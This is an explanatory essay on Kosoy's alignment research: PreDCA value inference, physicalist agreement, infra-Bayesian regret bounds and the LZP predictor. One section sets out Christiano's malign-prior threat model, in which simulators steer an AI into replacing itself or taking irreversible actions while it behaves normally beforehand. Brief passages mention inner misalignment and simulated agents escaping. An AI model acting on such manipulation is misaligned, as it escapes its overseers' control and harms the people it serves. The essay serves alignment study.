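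The simulated user would have one of these utility functions and look a fixed number of moves ahead. The experiment would then proceed as follows:

1. Give the inference program the world and the user's complete policy, but not the utility function or the number of moves.
2. Rank the candidate utility functions with PreDCA's formula.
3. Have an unlimited planner optimise the top-ranked function.
4. Measure how much reward the planner earns according to the user's real function.

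The reward in the last step is more informative than whether the program finds the exact function. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because different functions can recommend the same moves. The tester should also measure the reward in a second world with the same places but different moves, because a function that merely describes the user's habits may do well in the first world and badly in the second.

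The candidates should include the reversed functions and the contrived one. The tester should use the shortest description of the contrived function, which may be "do whatever a two-move planner with this goal would do" rather than a table of ten moves. If the tester penalizes rival policies for computing time, the same penalty should apply to the contrived function for running the planner.

Three other methods would help the tester interpret the results. The first copies the user, and any useful superimitator has to beat it. The second assumes the user is noisily rational. The third takes as input how many moves the user looks ahead, so it shows how much can be inferred from the policy when the user's limitation is known. If the third method works and PreDCA's formula doesn't, the problem is in the formula or its baseline. If both fail, the user's choices may not contain enough information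 to recover the utility function.

The tester should repeat the experiment for users who look from one to ten moves ahead. The baseline and the penalty for computing time have to stay the same throughout. A user who looks only one move ahead may reveal little about distant rewards but leaves the AI plenty of room to improve. Looking further ahead may reveal more, but it leaves less room, and almost none at ten moves. The approach is promising if the AI reliably earns more than the user over some range between these extremes, and if this range doesn't shrink in larger worlds.

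A second group of users should have biases unrelated to limited planning, such as a habit of returning to the last place that gave a reward. Success with the first group would support Kosoy's approach only for errors that come from limited planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that the second group's utility functions will be harder to recover. No result from either group could refute their theorem, because the tester chose the users and knows what they want.

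### Language models and people

A language model would be a more complicated subject, and a tester could ask it about thousands of choices. But a utility function that predicts the model's answers would not necessarily be its goal, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to any policy. A tester could train a model to pursue a known goal and then try to recover that goal, but would first have to check that the training had worked.

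When the user is a person, nobody knows the correct utility function to check the recovered one against. Kosoy replies that asking whether an AI is aligned already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reason to use an approximate model of human values. But astronomers who draw the sun's edge in slightly different places get nearly the same centre of mass, whereas two utility functions that fit the same smoker's behaviour can imply different answers about whether to buy them cigarettes.

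## Testing whether the AI's beliefs would agree with the user's

An AI that had recovered its user's utility function exactly could still do terrible things if its beliefs were wrong. For example, an AI that wants a river to be clean will poison it if it believes that the river is a simulation and that the people running the simulation will clean a million real rivers in return.

Kosoy therefore defines an aligned AI in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* as one that approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function and calculates that expected value from the user's beliefs. These are the beliefs the AI starts from, so it will end up knowing more than the user if it then sees more evidence.

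The basic version of Physicalist Superimitation uses the AI's own probabilities, so it relies on them being close to the user's. Kosoy expects them to be close because of an unproved conjecture about physicalist agents. Her claim that the protocol prevents inner misalignment depends on the same conjecture. She uses "inner misalignment" to mean that a learning algorithm settles on a model of the world that is itself an agent with harmful goals. As far as she can tell, no other protocol comes with an explanation of how to prevent this robustly.

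### How simulators could steer an AI

The threat she has in mind comes from an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Kosoy and Appel gave it as one reason for developing physicalism, and Kosoy explained it to Filan on AXRP.

A cartesian agent needs long bridge rules to get from the laws of physics to what its camera shows. Intelligent beings in another universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate what the AI would see here and record the result somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI could then explain its observations either as those of a machine in our universe or as readings of the simulators' record. The first explanation has to specify, as a brute fact, that the agent is this machine and not another one or a clump of dust. The second gives a reason for singling out this machine, which is that the simulators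 want to influence it.

Suppose our physics takes 300 bits to describe and the bridge rules take 200, for a total of 500. The simulators' universe takes 320 bits, but finding their record takes only 160, for a total of 480. The simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, so its prior probability is about a million (2²⁰) times higher. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, the simulation hypothesis was 100 bits shorter, which gives a factor of about 10³⁰.

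Evidence doesn't correct this, because the simulators copy what the AI would see in the real world. Every observation fits both hypotheses equally well, and the odds stay at a million to one. The simulators wait for an important moment before making the simulation differ from the real world. In the simulation, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program they chose, and something horrible happens if it doesn't. Neither happens in the real world, so the AI would soon discover its mistake, but only after replacing itself.

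Filan added that the AI might never discover the mistake. If the threat is bad enough, the AI always obeys, so it never sees what would have happened if it had disobeyed. Kosoy thinks an AI that only makes predictions would be no safer, since the simulators could make it output a prediction that does irreversible damage.

### Doubts about the threat

Mark Xu's summary of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, makes the first step look easy. Very few bits can specify a lawful universe, and even a cellular automaton as simple as Conway's Game of Life can produce very rich outcomes.

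Later steps are harder. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), an essay by a former sceptic, lists what the simulators would need. Their universe has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life that isn't written into its description. It probably has to do so fairly quickly, because a very late date takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have vast computing power and care deeply about influencing other universes. The AI must also be able to work out what they want.

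The former sceptic now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw. AIXI's starting beliefs don't account for the fact that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. An agent with those beliefs would be surprised to find itself running inside a robot and could draw strange conclusions as a result. The essay compares this to someone who infers that a creator wanted them to exist because it seems so unlikely that they would be a thinking being rather than a rock. Its author still guesses that these beliefs are probably not dangerous in practice.

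Wei Dai, whose reply the essay quotes, argued that if one simulation takes about as many bits to specify as the real planet, a trillion simulations together outweigh the planet by a trillion to one. However, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that AIXI's starting beliefs are uncomputable, so nobody inside a computable universe could use them or simulate anyone who did. A commenter on the post replied that understanding a method well enough to influence it often takes much less than running it.

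Readers of the 2025 essay also disagreed about whether a known guarantee removes the danger. The guarantee limits the total prediction error of an agent with these beliefs to at most about the number of bits in the true description. If that description is 500 bits long, an AI that favours the simulation by a million to one stays well within the limit, because it loses only about 20 bits when the simulators' false prediction fails. The guarantee allows that error whether it concerns the weather or an action nobody can undo.

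### The conjecture

Kosoy first responds that physicalist hypotheses have no bridge rules, so simulators gain nothing by putting their record in a convenient place. They also gain nothing by running a trillion identical copies, since the theory doesn't count copies.

She then wants a theorem about agreement. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and each knows the other's final probability for some event, knows that the other knows, and so on, those probabilities must be equal. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that this fails to protect cartesian agents because they don't really have the same prior. Even if their priors look identical on paper, Alice's is about Alice's observations and Bob's is about Bob's. She guessed that physicalists would satisfy a similar theorem, and in 2023 she named the guess the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture:

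*If two physicalist agents inhabit one universe, begin with similar priors and see mostly the same evidence, their beliefs will end up similar.*

Her argument for it compares two pairs of agents. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob, so simulators have more reason to simulate her. If both are cartesian, Alice gives more weight to being in a simulation than Bob does. If Bob also comes to believe he is in a simulation, he will often believe it is a different one, run by beings who want to influence him.

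Now suppose Alice and Bob are both physicalists, and some universe contains simulators who want to reproduce Alice's point of view. Alice watches Bob closely, so the simulators have to simulate Bob too. Bob expects to have whatever experiences a universe gives his program, regardless of why the program is run. He therefore has to take this simulation as seriously as Alice does, even though the simulators didn't make it for him.

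We can illustrate the difference with the earlier numbers. Suppose Bob is cartesian and finding his observations inside Alice's simulation takes 200 bits, because the simulators recorded only Alice's in a convenient place.

| Agent | Ordinary world (bits) | Alice's simulation (bits) | Starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, cartesian | 300 + 200 = 500 | 320 + 160 = 480 | A million to one for the simulation |
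| Bob, cartesian | 300 + 200 = 500 | 320 + 200 = 520 | A million to one against |
| Alice, physicalist | 300 | 320 | A million to one against |
| Bob, physicalist | 300 | 320 | A million to one against |

Physicalism changes two things here. The physicalists agree with each other, and they reject the simulation. The conjecture is only about the agreement, and the rejection depends on the numbers. If the simulators' universe took 280 bits, both physicalists would favour the simulation by a million to one. They would still agree, so an AI in Alice's place would count as aligned by Kosoy's definition, since its user would have acted on the same belief, but the simulators could still steer it.

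### A rough copy of the user

In the protocol, the AI is in Alice's position and the user is in Bob's. Kosoy herself raises the objection that simulators might need only a rough copy of the user to fool the AI. The real user wouldn't recognise the copy as themself and so would ignore the simulation hypothesis, while the AI would take it seriously.

Kosoy isn't sure that a rough copy would be enough, because the AI must be unable to tell the simulation from the real world. If it is enough, she suggests changing the procedure that detects agents to accept rough copies too.

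A small calculation gives her first reply some support. Suppose the user answers one yes-or-no question, and the copy gives the same answer with probability f ≥ ½. Under complete Knightian uncertainty about the user's answer, the bridge transform implies that the simulation runs the program for that answer with probability at least 2f − 1. This lower bound is 0 for a copy that does no better than chance, 0.9 for one that is right 95% of the time, and 1 for a perfect copy. So if a copy is good enough to fool the AI about this answer, a physicalist user would also have to take it seriously.

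However, Kosoy's earlier reasoning about a device that predicts one of the user's answers implies that a copy isn't the user if it gets every visible word right but has none of the thoughts behind them. Her first reply therefore works only if imitating what the AI sees of a person requires simulating most of that person's thinking. Her second reply would let the AI find a user inside the simulation, but it wouldn't by itself make the real user believe they might be inside it.

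### What the conjecture assumes

Even a proof would protect only users who reason as physicalists, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether people do. Under the original theory, she would also have needed to explain how the monotonicity principle could apply to what humans want on reflection. The revised definitions seem to remove that difficulty, but they are not evidence that people reason this way.

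The priors also have to be close. Kosoy presumes that the AI's prior would differ from the user's about as much as two priors that measure simplicity in different programming languages, and hopes that translating between the languages is not too complicated. Shared evidence can lead both to the same conclusion despite such a difference. Suppose the AI starts at about a thousand to one for theory A over theory B, the user starts at a thousand to one for B, and each day's evidence favours A by one bit, doubling the odds. After 30 days, the AI is at about a trillion to one for A and the user at about a million to one, so they agree for practical purposes.

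On the fifth day, though, the AI favors A by about 33,000 to one while the user still favors B by 32 to one. If the AI does something irreversible that day, agreeing later won't undo it. Kosoy acknowledges that the real world contains such traps, so the difference in priors matters, though perhaps not critically.

Simulation hypotheses make this assumption harder to satisfy. They predict the same observations as the ordinary world until the decisive moment, so earlier evidence can't make the AI's and the user's beliefs about them converge. Their priors on these hypotheses have to be close from the start. Kosoy's fallback is for the protocol to rely more on the user's prior, which the AI would infer. But a user's choices may reveal only the product of their prior and their utility function, so the AI may be unable to infer the prior separately.

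A prior can also be dangerous without any simulators. If an AI is certain that running a program never has side effects, it may simulate a malign agent to study it, and the agent may escape. A user who thought escape was possible would not have endorsed the experiment.

Finally, the conjecture requires the two agents to share most of their evidence, but a useful AI will soon have read far more than its user. The argument about Alice and Bob mainly requires the AI to keep watching the user closely. Making the conjecture precise would mean settling whether close observation is enough.

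### What someone could check now

Nobody appears to have proved the conjecture, refuted it or stated it formally since 2023. Kosoy's later review of progress on her agenda lists several new results, but none is about agreement. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* contains no agreement theorem either. Proving one would probably first require the learning theory that the paper calls for, including regret bounds.

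Agreement is hard to define formally because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no update rule, so an agent generally has no well-defined belief "after the evidence". Kosoy therefore means similarity in some behavioural sense. One option is to give the AI the same loss function as the user and evaluate its chosen policy using the user's beliefs. The two agents agree if, for every loss function on some list, the user would expect almost no extra loss from letting the AI choose.

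A tester could then work out the smallest case, which has one ordinary universe, one simulation, and two programs, which are the AI's response and the user's response to a signal that both see. If each response is yes or no, a computer can quickly check all 256 substitutions. The tester would vary the lengths of the two descriptions and the accuracy of the user's copy, and record when the two agents start to prefer different policies. Allowing two possible signals gives four programs, 16 computational universes and about 18 billion billion substitutions, so larger cases need a method that doesn't check every substitution.

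Disagreement would be more informative than agreement, because the conjecture would be false as stated if two agents met every condition in the formal statement and still chose very different policies. Universes with a detailed AI and a rough user are the obvious place to look for disagreement.

### Why today's AI systems don't settle it

Researchers can't observe whether physicalist agents agree, because nobody has built one. Developers don't give a language model an explicit prior over universes, and two models that hold similar beliefs may have learned them from similar text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes a significant gap between typical training methods and theorists' models of them, and says it is still an open question which design choices favour helpful or deceptive behaviour. A record of good behaviour wouldn't help much either, because an AI that believed in Christiano's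 simulators would behave normally until the moment the simulators had chosen.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* comes closest to a contrary view. It speculates that agentic behaviour in AI systems, including language models, may eventually resemble that of physicalist agents. Researchers could look for signs of this, such as whether more capable systems stop treating their own inputs as special, the way the agent did when it thought a towel over its camera might change physics. This would be evidence about whether AI systems become physicalists, but it would not show whether two physicalists agree.

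Kosoy raised a similar possibility with Filan, that some cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own. AIXI couldn't, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's own source code and AIXI's is infinitely long. An agent with access to a computer that could run a short version of its code might discover physicalism, which would ease some of the problems with simulators. She still saw advantages in making the agent a physicalist from the start.

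## Running the learning algorithms

There is still no learning theory for physicalist agents, but Kosoy and Appel have proved many results about simpler infra-Bayesian learners, which choose repeatedly among actions or predict the next item in a sequence. This work is close to ordinary machine-learning theory, and some of its algorithms are explicit enough to program.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers an agent to have learned a fact when it behaves as well as possible given that fact. A regret bound limits how much the agent loses before it behaves that well. If a protocol needs an AI to learn a person's values, such a bound would help show whether the AI can learn them in a practical amount of time.

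### Regret when nature can choose

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or "arms". Arm A pays 0.5 on average. Arm B's average can be anything between 0.3 and 0.9, and it can change from round to round. Theorists call whatever determines these unspecified probabilities "nature".

Ordinary regret compares the agent's total reward with what the best arm would have earned on average. Arm B has no fixed average, so infra-Bayesian regret uses the best guaranteed reward instead. A guarantees 0.5 per round and B only 0.3, so an agent following the worst-case rule picks A. An agent that plays B for 1,000 rounds while B stays at 0.3 earns 300 instead of 500, a regret of 200.

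If B stayed at 0.9, the same agent would earn 900. Its regret would still be 200, because regret is calculated from the worst behaviour the hypothesis allows. An agent that always plays A has no regret, even if B would have earned it 400 more.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes this standard less conservative than it looks. If B gives a reward of 0.9 every round, then "B gives at least 0.8" and "B gives between 0.3 and 0.9" are both true. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class must get nearly the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees, which here is 0.8 per round. It therefore has to try B often enough to learn whether B gives at least that much.

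Regret also sums losses over the whole run, so early gains can cancel later losses. Suppose B gives a reward of 0.9 per round for 500 rounds and then 0.3 for 1,000. An agent that plays B throughout earns 450 + 300 = 750, the same as A would have given over 1,500 rounds. Its regret is 0, although it lost 200 compared with A in the last 1,000 rounds. A plot of the losses over time would show this, so it should accompany the total.

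### Bandits with unspecified probabilities

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied bandits in which each arm has a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of trips out of a residential neighbourhood is fixed but unknown. The model does not specify how those trips divide between the beach and the cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and the lights.

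Her algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the results so far. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results can shrink the set substantially, then picks again. If the agent earns less than the guaranteed reward, the results help it narrow the set.

Kosoy proved that IUCB's regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so 100 times as many rounds bring only about 10 times as much regret. The theorem assumes that linear equations on the expected outcome define each hypothesis, and that a few unknown numbers determine those equations. The bound also grows with two other quantities, one that depends on the angle at which a hypothesis meets the edge of the set of possible outcomes and one that depends on how unevenly the equations are scaled. Kosoy constructed problems in which each quantity makes regret high, so no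 bound of this form can omit either.

The constants in the bound are large. Consider a small case with a two-dimensional family of hypotheses, one equation, four possible outcomes, rewards between −1 and 1, and favourable values (2 and 1) for the scale and angle. After a million rounds, the version of the theorem for finite outcome sets limits regret to about 19 million, but no agent could lose more than 2 million in that time. The guarantee is not useful until well past 150 million rounds. IUCB may do far better in practice, but someone would have to run it to find out.

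The theorem doesn't cover the description of arm B, "between 0.3 and 0.9", because it is an inequality. Kosoy reports that when the reward is the agent's only feedback, simple families of inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. She proved that for a related family, regret grows at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), where N is the number of rounds and D is the dimension of the space of arms. With D = 21, any agent has an average regret of at least about 46,000 over a million rounds in the limiting case, whereas √N is 1,000.

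The thesis leaves out computing cost and contains no experiments. The closest experiment it cites is on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, a special case of Kosoy's setting. Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband tested an algorithm that, like IUCB, acts on optimistic estimates. It often did better than Exp3, a standard method for adversarial problems, although the theorem they proved for it was no stronger than the one for Exp3. Kosoy showed that IUCB's regret in such games sometimes grows only as the logarithm of N. This may hint at why optimistic methods do well, but her proof is about IUCB, which O'Donoghue and his colleagues didn't test.

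### A market of hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) dropped the requirement for linear equations. Its models can assign any convex set of distributions to each action, and nature can respond to everything the agent has done so far. Appel and Kosoy suggest a household robot as an application. Fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the robot can only narrow down what people will do.

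The method combines an estimator, which predicts what each action will lead to, with a second algorithm, E2D, which uses the predictions to choose an action. E2D sets the probability of each action so that the agent does well under every model whose predictions are hard to tell apart from the estimator's current ones. If the agent's choices would do badly under a model, they should at least produce evidence for or against that model.

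The estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money when the market's predictions violate that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the predictions kept violating a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed this total, which is impossible, so the violations of a true hypothesis must be limited.

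Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose an arm's reward is at least 0.7 under a true hypothesis, its actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the pessimist profits from the error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof shows that the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds is at most about 470, with 99% probability.

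For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. Appel and Kosoy also studied problems divided into episodes, such as a game with S states and A actions that restarts each time. Over T episodes of H steps, the regret bound grows roughly as H√(S³AT). An earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3, which is worse in the long run but depends less on the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms and allow for different reward scales, the new bound is lower only after S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions.

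The new result still requires the true environment to satisfy at least one model in the class, although that model can be vague. The fresh start after each episode is a stronger restriction, because it rules out mistakes whose effects last beyond the episode.

Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for episodes isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its regret. But the basic estimator is computable whenever the lists of hypotheses and outcomes are finite, so a program for two arms and a dozen hypotheses should be feasible.

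### Predictions that list possibilities

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers learners that use no probabilities. For each question, the learner gives a set of possible answers. For example, if a Python file begins "2=", the next character has to be another "=", but after "2==" it could be a digit or a letter. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the real answer isn't in its set, and an underconfidence mistake if its set includes an answer that the true rule forbids.

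In the classical version of this problem, where each hypothesis allows exactly one answer, the number of unavoidable mistakes either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N, the number of questions. Kosoy proved that the new setting adds one possibility, growth of roughly √N, assuming that the set of answers is finite and the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses.

Vague answers make learning harder. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, a learner can limit itself to 9 mistakes by always siding with the majority, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Kosoy's example also has 1,000 hypotheses, but each allows the answer to be 0 or 1 everywhere except at one particular position, where it must be 1. The worst case is then 999 mistakes. A learner that answers "0 or 1" where only 1 is possible sees a 1 and never discovers that its answer was too vague.

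Counting underconfidence mistakes requires knowing the true rule, so a tester has to generate data from a rule they wrote themselves instead of using real data. Kosoy's results bound the number of mistakes but not the computing time.

### Predicting repetitive sequences

The most practical algorithm comes from the newest work, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026). Kosoy looked for methods that predict the next symbol of a sequence quickly and with few mistakes, and replaced description complexity, which is uncomputable, with computable measures of repetitiveness.

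Her main algorithm, LZP, uses the same idea as common file compressors. It splits the sequence so far into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has already appeared. To predict the next symbol, LZP finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and predicts the symbol that most often came next. After seeing the actual symbol, it discards the occurrences that were followed by a different one. When none are left, it starts a new piece.

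In the sequence abababab…, the pieces are "a", "b" and everything after that. LZP has no basis for predicting the first three symbols. After that, its only voter is the "a" at the start, which is always right, so LZP makes at most three mistakes however long the sequence is.

In general, each mistake within a piece eliminates at least half of the voters. With m pieces and n symbols, the number of mistakes is therefore at most

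m × (1 + log₂ n).

For 1,024 symbols of abababab…, this gives 3 × 11 = 33, compared with an actual maximum of 3. The Fibonacci word is built by starting with 0 and 01 and repeatedly joining the last two strings, which gives 010, 01001 and so on. It never settles into a repeating cycle, but its first million symbols form only 29 pieces, so LZP makes at most 607 mistakes.

LZP is also efficient. It stores the pieces instead of the full sequence, and its running time per symbol is polynomial in the size of this compressed record. Kosoy's other algorithm, HDP, predicts sequences in which a simple machine can compute any symbol from the digits of its position. Unlike LZP, HDP requires the number base of these digits as an input, and the wrong base can make a simple sequence look complicated.

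Noise is a more serious limitation. If a faulty sensor flips 1% of a million symbols in the Fibonacci word, and each flip adds one piece, the limit rises from 607 to about 210,000. LZP also takes no actions, and its guarantee involves no sets of probabilities, so it contributes to the agenda's search for a usable form of simplicity but not to infra-Bayesian decision-making.

Kosoy says that Google Gemini and Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the paper outside the introduction, working from her research notes, which contained the algorithms and proof outlines but not every detail. She reviewed the result and takes responsibility for it. The proof of LZP's mistake bound is short enough to check by hand, but the fast implementation relies on a complicated data structure from other researchers.

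Two sequels appeared within six months. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers machines that read a position's digits from right to left, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) is about a trade-off between efficiency and the range of sequences an algorithm can handle.

### What a tester could measure

The main texts of these works report no simulations of the new algorithms, so the guarantees in the table are theorems.

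| Problem | Guarantee | Main assumption | Is the algorithm efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits with linear hypotheses | Regret of about √N | Equations from a known family govern expected outcomes | Not analysed |
| General decisions, in episodes | Regret of about √T | Some model in the class is true, and each episode starts afresh | No |
| Sets of possible answers | Constant, about √N, or proportional to N | The true rule is in the class | The results count only mistakes |
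| Repetitive sequences | At most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes | None, but the limit is useful only when m is small | Yes |

LZP is the easiest to run. A slow version that searches the whole history at every step would be enough for sequences of a few thousand symbols. If it made more mistakes than the proven limit, either the program or the proof would be wrong. The tester could then compare it with a small neural network on clean sequences, noisy ones and ordinary files. Kosoy acknowledges that deep learning is extremely successful at this kind of prediction but says theorists can prove few strong mistake bounds for it.

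Anyone with a file compressor can also check whether the theorem gives a meaningful limit for real data. For a million symbols, the limit is below a million only if there are fewer than about 48,000 pieces, so the average piece must be at least 21 symbols long. Kosoy argues for LZP on the grounds that hierarchical structure is common in the world. If typical files have much shorter pieces, that structure isn't repetitive enough for her guarantee to apply.

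For the decision algorithms, a tester could use arms A and B with a short list of hypotheses about B, and let nature follow several strategies:

- hold B at 0.3;
- hold B at 0.9;
- pay well until the agent favours B, then drop to 0.3.

The comparison should include Exp3 and a bandit algorithm that assumes each arm's average reward is fixed. The infra-Bayesian agent should come close to 0.5 per round against every strategy, and close to the higher guarantee when one of its more favourable hypotheses is true. If Exp3 does as well in every case, the experiment would give no practical reason to prefer the infra-Bayesian agent, although two arms may be too few to show a difference.

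If Omega predicts correctly in every round of Newcomb's problem, an ordinary bandit algorithm would try each option and soon settle on taking one box, so success wouldn't be evidence for infra-Bayesianism. A more informative version would make the contents of the opaque box depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The agent would then have to learn how its payoffs depend on its whole policy.

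### What learning means for a physicalist agent

None of these algorithms uses the bridge transform. Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents, which a future regret bound could use.

She starts from the problem of traps. An agent can't safely learn physics by trial and error if some errors are permanent. But it can learn mathematics that way, because it can run programs as often as it likes if running them has no side effects. In her proposal, the agent therefore keeps a fixed prior about the physical universe and learns only what programs output. With enough computing time, it could work out which plan is best under that prior.

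The agent has three parts. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs whatever calculations it receives, including rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses those calculations and uses the results to write a program. The Controller then runs that program, using the agent's real sensors and actions. During training, the Learner interacts only with the Simulator. Deployment begins once the Controller has its program.

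Suppose a door opens if the agent pulls the correct one of two levers, and the agent knows that the left lever is correct if the number of primes below a million is even. If training is too short to count the primes, the agent can do no better than guess, with a one-half chance of error. If there is time to count them, the Simulator finds 78,498, the Learner writes a program that pulls the left lever, and the chance of error falls to zero. But if the correct lever depends on how somebody wired the door, the agent can't calculate which one it is and has to rely on its prior about the wiring.

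Roughly, the definition requires the agent's extra loss, compared with the best program it could have written, to shrink towards zero as training time grows. This must hold for every hypothesis about mathematics in the agent's class. The extra loss must also be small relative to the probability that the agent exists, so an agent can't pass merely because it is unlikely to exist.

Randomness complicates the definition. A learner often has to test a random sample of cases, because otherwise the cases it plans to check could be exactly the atypical ones. But if the universe runs a vast number of copies of the agent, some copy will draw a misleading sample, and physicalist losses can depend on what any copy does. Kosoy's definition therefore allows for randomised policies that are very close to a policy with a low loss.

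The definition also deliberately ignores possible side effects of training, such as suffering in a simulated mind or a simulated agent escaping the simulation. Kosoy argues that nothing inside the Simulator is likely to learn how to attack other computers, because it receives no observations from outside. She adds that the agent might make itself safer by modifying its own code, but expects this to require a carefully designed prior. These arguments are informal, and a regret bound based on the definition wouldn't cover the side effects.

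Kosoy has not given an algorithm for the Learner or a proof that any algorithm meets the definition. She has not specified how quickly the extra loss should shrink, but she expects the rate to depend on the description complexity of the true hypothesis and on how much computation is needed to test it. In Newcomb-like problems where Omega responds to the agent's probabilities, she suspects the agent's behaviour will approach the ideal if Omega's response changes only gradually with those probabilities, but this is unproved.

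Even a proof might guarantee little within a realistic training time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when some actions are irreversible, coming close to the best Bayesian plan is NP-hard, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. This means no known method can solve all such problems efficiently. The proposal avoids learning about traps by trial and error, but the Learner still has to plan around them, and the time this takes could grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

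## Building the smallest complete prototype

Nobody has an algorithm for the Learner, so running the whole protocol requires carrying out Kosoy's specification literally. This is possible only in a world small enough for a computer to check every case.

### Where the protocol stands in Kosoy's plan

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a plan for getting from theory to a working system. Researchers would first solve the main problems in the theory of agents, and until that work is much more advanced, Kosoy gives the protocol second priority at best. She expects the protocol to pass through these stages:

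1. An informal model takes its ideas from mathematics but isn't fully rigorous. Kosoy placed the protocol here in 2023.
2. A toy model is rigorous but makes completely unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power. Researchers would study whether it is aligned and gradually make the assumptions more realistic.
3. A semi-realistic model is one that people could conceivably build in a utopia, for example if all research on AI capabilities stopped and they had a century to work.
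4. An implementation could be anything from code with formally verified guarantees to an algorithm only loosely based on the model.

An early toy model in the second stage might need time proportional to the number of states in a hypothesis, whereas a later one would have to run in time that grows modestly with the length of the hypothesis's description. For example, a row of 100 switches takes one line to describe but has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

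The protocol still seems to be at the first stage. Kosoy's later review of the agenda lists new results on learning, bargaining between agents and how long programs take to run, but no toy model of the protocol. No code or toy model for PreDCA, Physicalist Superimitation or Computational Superimitation appears to be public.

A team of trainee researchers once planned to construct simple agents, check whether PreDCA's formulas assigned them sensible goals, and then build a demonstration. Kosoy welcomed the project but called its scope extremely ambitious, and estimated that real-world demonstrations would take many people many years. She advised the team to begin with the simpler cartesian versions of the formulas. She also asked them to avoid practical implementations that could compete with neural networks, because of the risks. The team replied that they meant to work only in a toy setting.

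Other researchers have built things that resemble parts of the protocol. DeepMind (2022) described an algorithm that discovers agents from data, using the example of a mouse that may slip on three icy squares on its way to some cheese. The essay *unsupervised agent discovery* is about finding agents in unlabeled simulation data and comes with running code that merges agents that behave identically. Neither uses the bridge transform. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does, but its toy agent has no user to serve.

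### A cabin with three programs

This invented world is small enough to work out by hand. A person in a cabin sees whether the weather is cold or warm, then decides whether to press a button that starts an AI. If the AI starts, it decides whether to turn on a heater. The AI can't see anything and makes only this choice.

The world has three programs, which compute the person's choice when it is cold, the person's choice when it is warm, and the AI's choice. Each has two possible outputs, so there are 2³ = 8 computational universes. A physical history consists of the weather, whether the person pressed the button and, if they did, whether the heater came on, so there are six histories. Suppose there is complete Knightian uncertainty about the weather and all three outputs.

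The weather and the outputs determine the history, so the bridge transform is easy to calculate. The set α contains the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. It can include only universes compatible with the history that occurred, because the substitution test would pair any other universe with a history that Θ rules out. The conservative transform puts every compatible universe in α.

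| History | Universes left open | Programs the universe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, button not pressed | 4 of 8 | Person when cold |
| Cold, button pressed, heater off | 2 of 8 | Person when cold, AI |
| Cold, button pressed, heater on | 2 of 8 | Person when cold, AI |

The three warm histories are the same, except that the person's other program replaces the first. These results match common sense, since the universe runs the AI only if somebody starts it and doesn't run the person's response to warm weather on a cold day. The liberal transform also accepts smaller sets, so under it the universe may also run the other programs.

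The next step in PreDCA is to identify precursors. In the prototype, a neighbour also makes a yes-or-no choice that has no effect on the cabin. Kosoy counts an agent as a precursor if, under some policy it could have followed, the AI's code doesn't run. "Doesn't run" could mean that the code certainly doesn't run or that it might not, and the result depends on which meaning the programmer chooses.

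| Meaning of "doesn't run" | Precursors, conservative transform | Precursors, liberal transform |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly doesn't run | Person | Nobody |
| Might not run | Person and neighbour | Person and neighbour |

The neighbour qualifies in the second row because the person might leave the button alone whatever the neighbour does. Only the first meaning combined with the conservative transform gives the right answer. Ogren introduced that transform three years after Kosoy proposed PreDCA. More detailed uncertainty about the person might make the other combinations work too, but somebody would have to specify it.

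The cabin is too small to test the agency measure. With two decisions there are only four policies, so no policy can score more than 2 bits with a uniform baseline. If the person presses the button when it is cold and not when it is warm, a thermostat wired to the button would do the same, and any threshold that admits the person would also admit the thermostat. The tester therefore has to specify in the program which one is the user.

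### What the user expects of the AI

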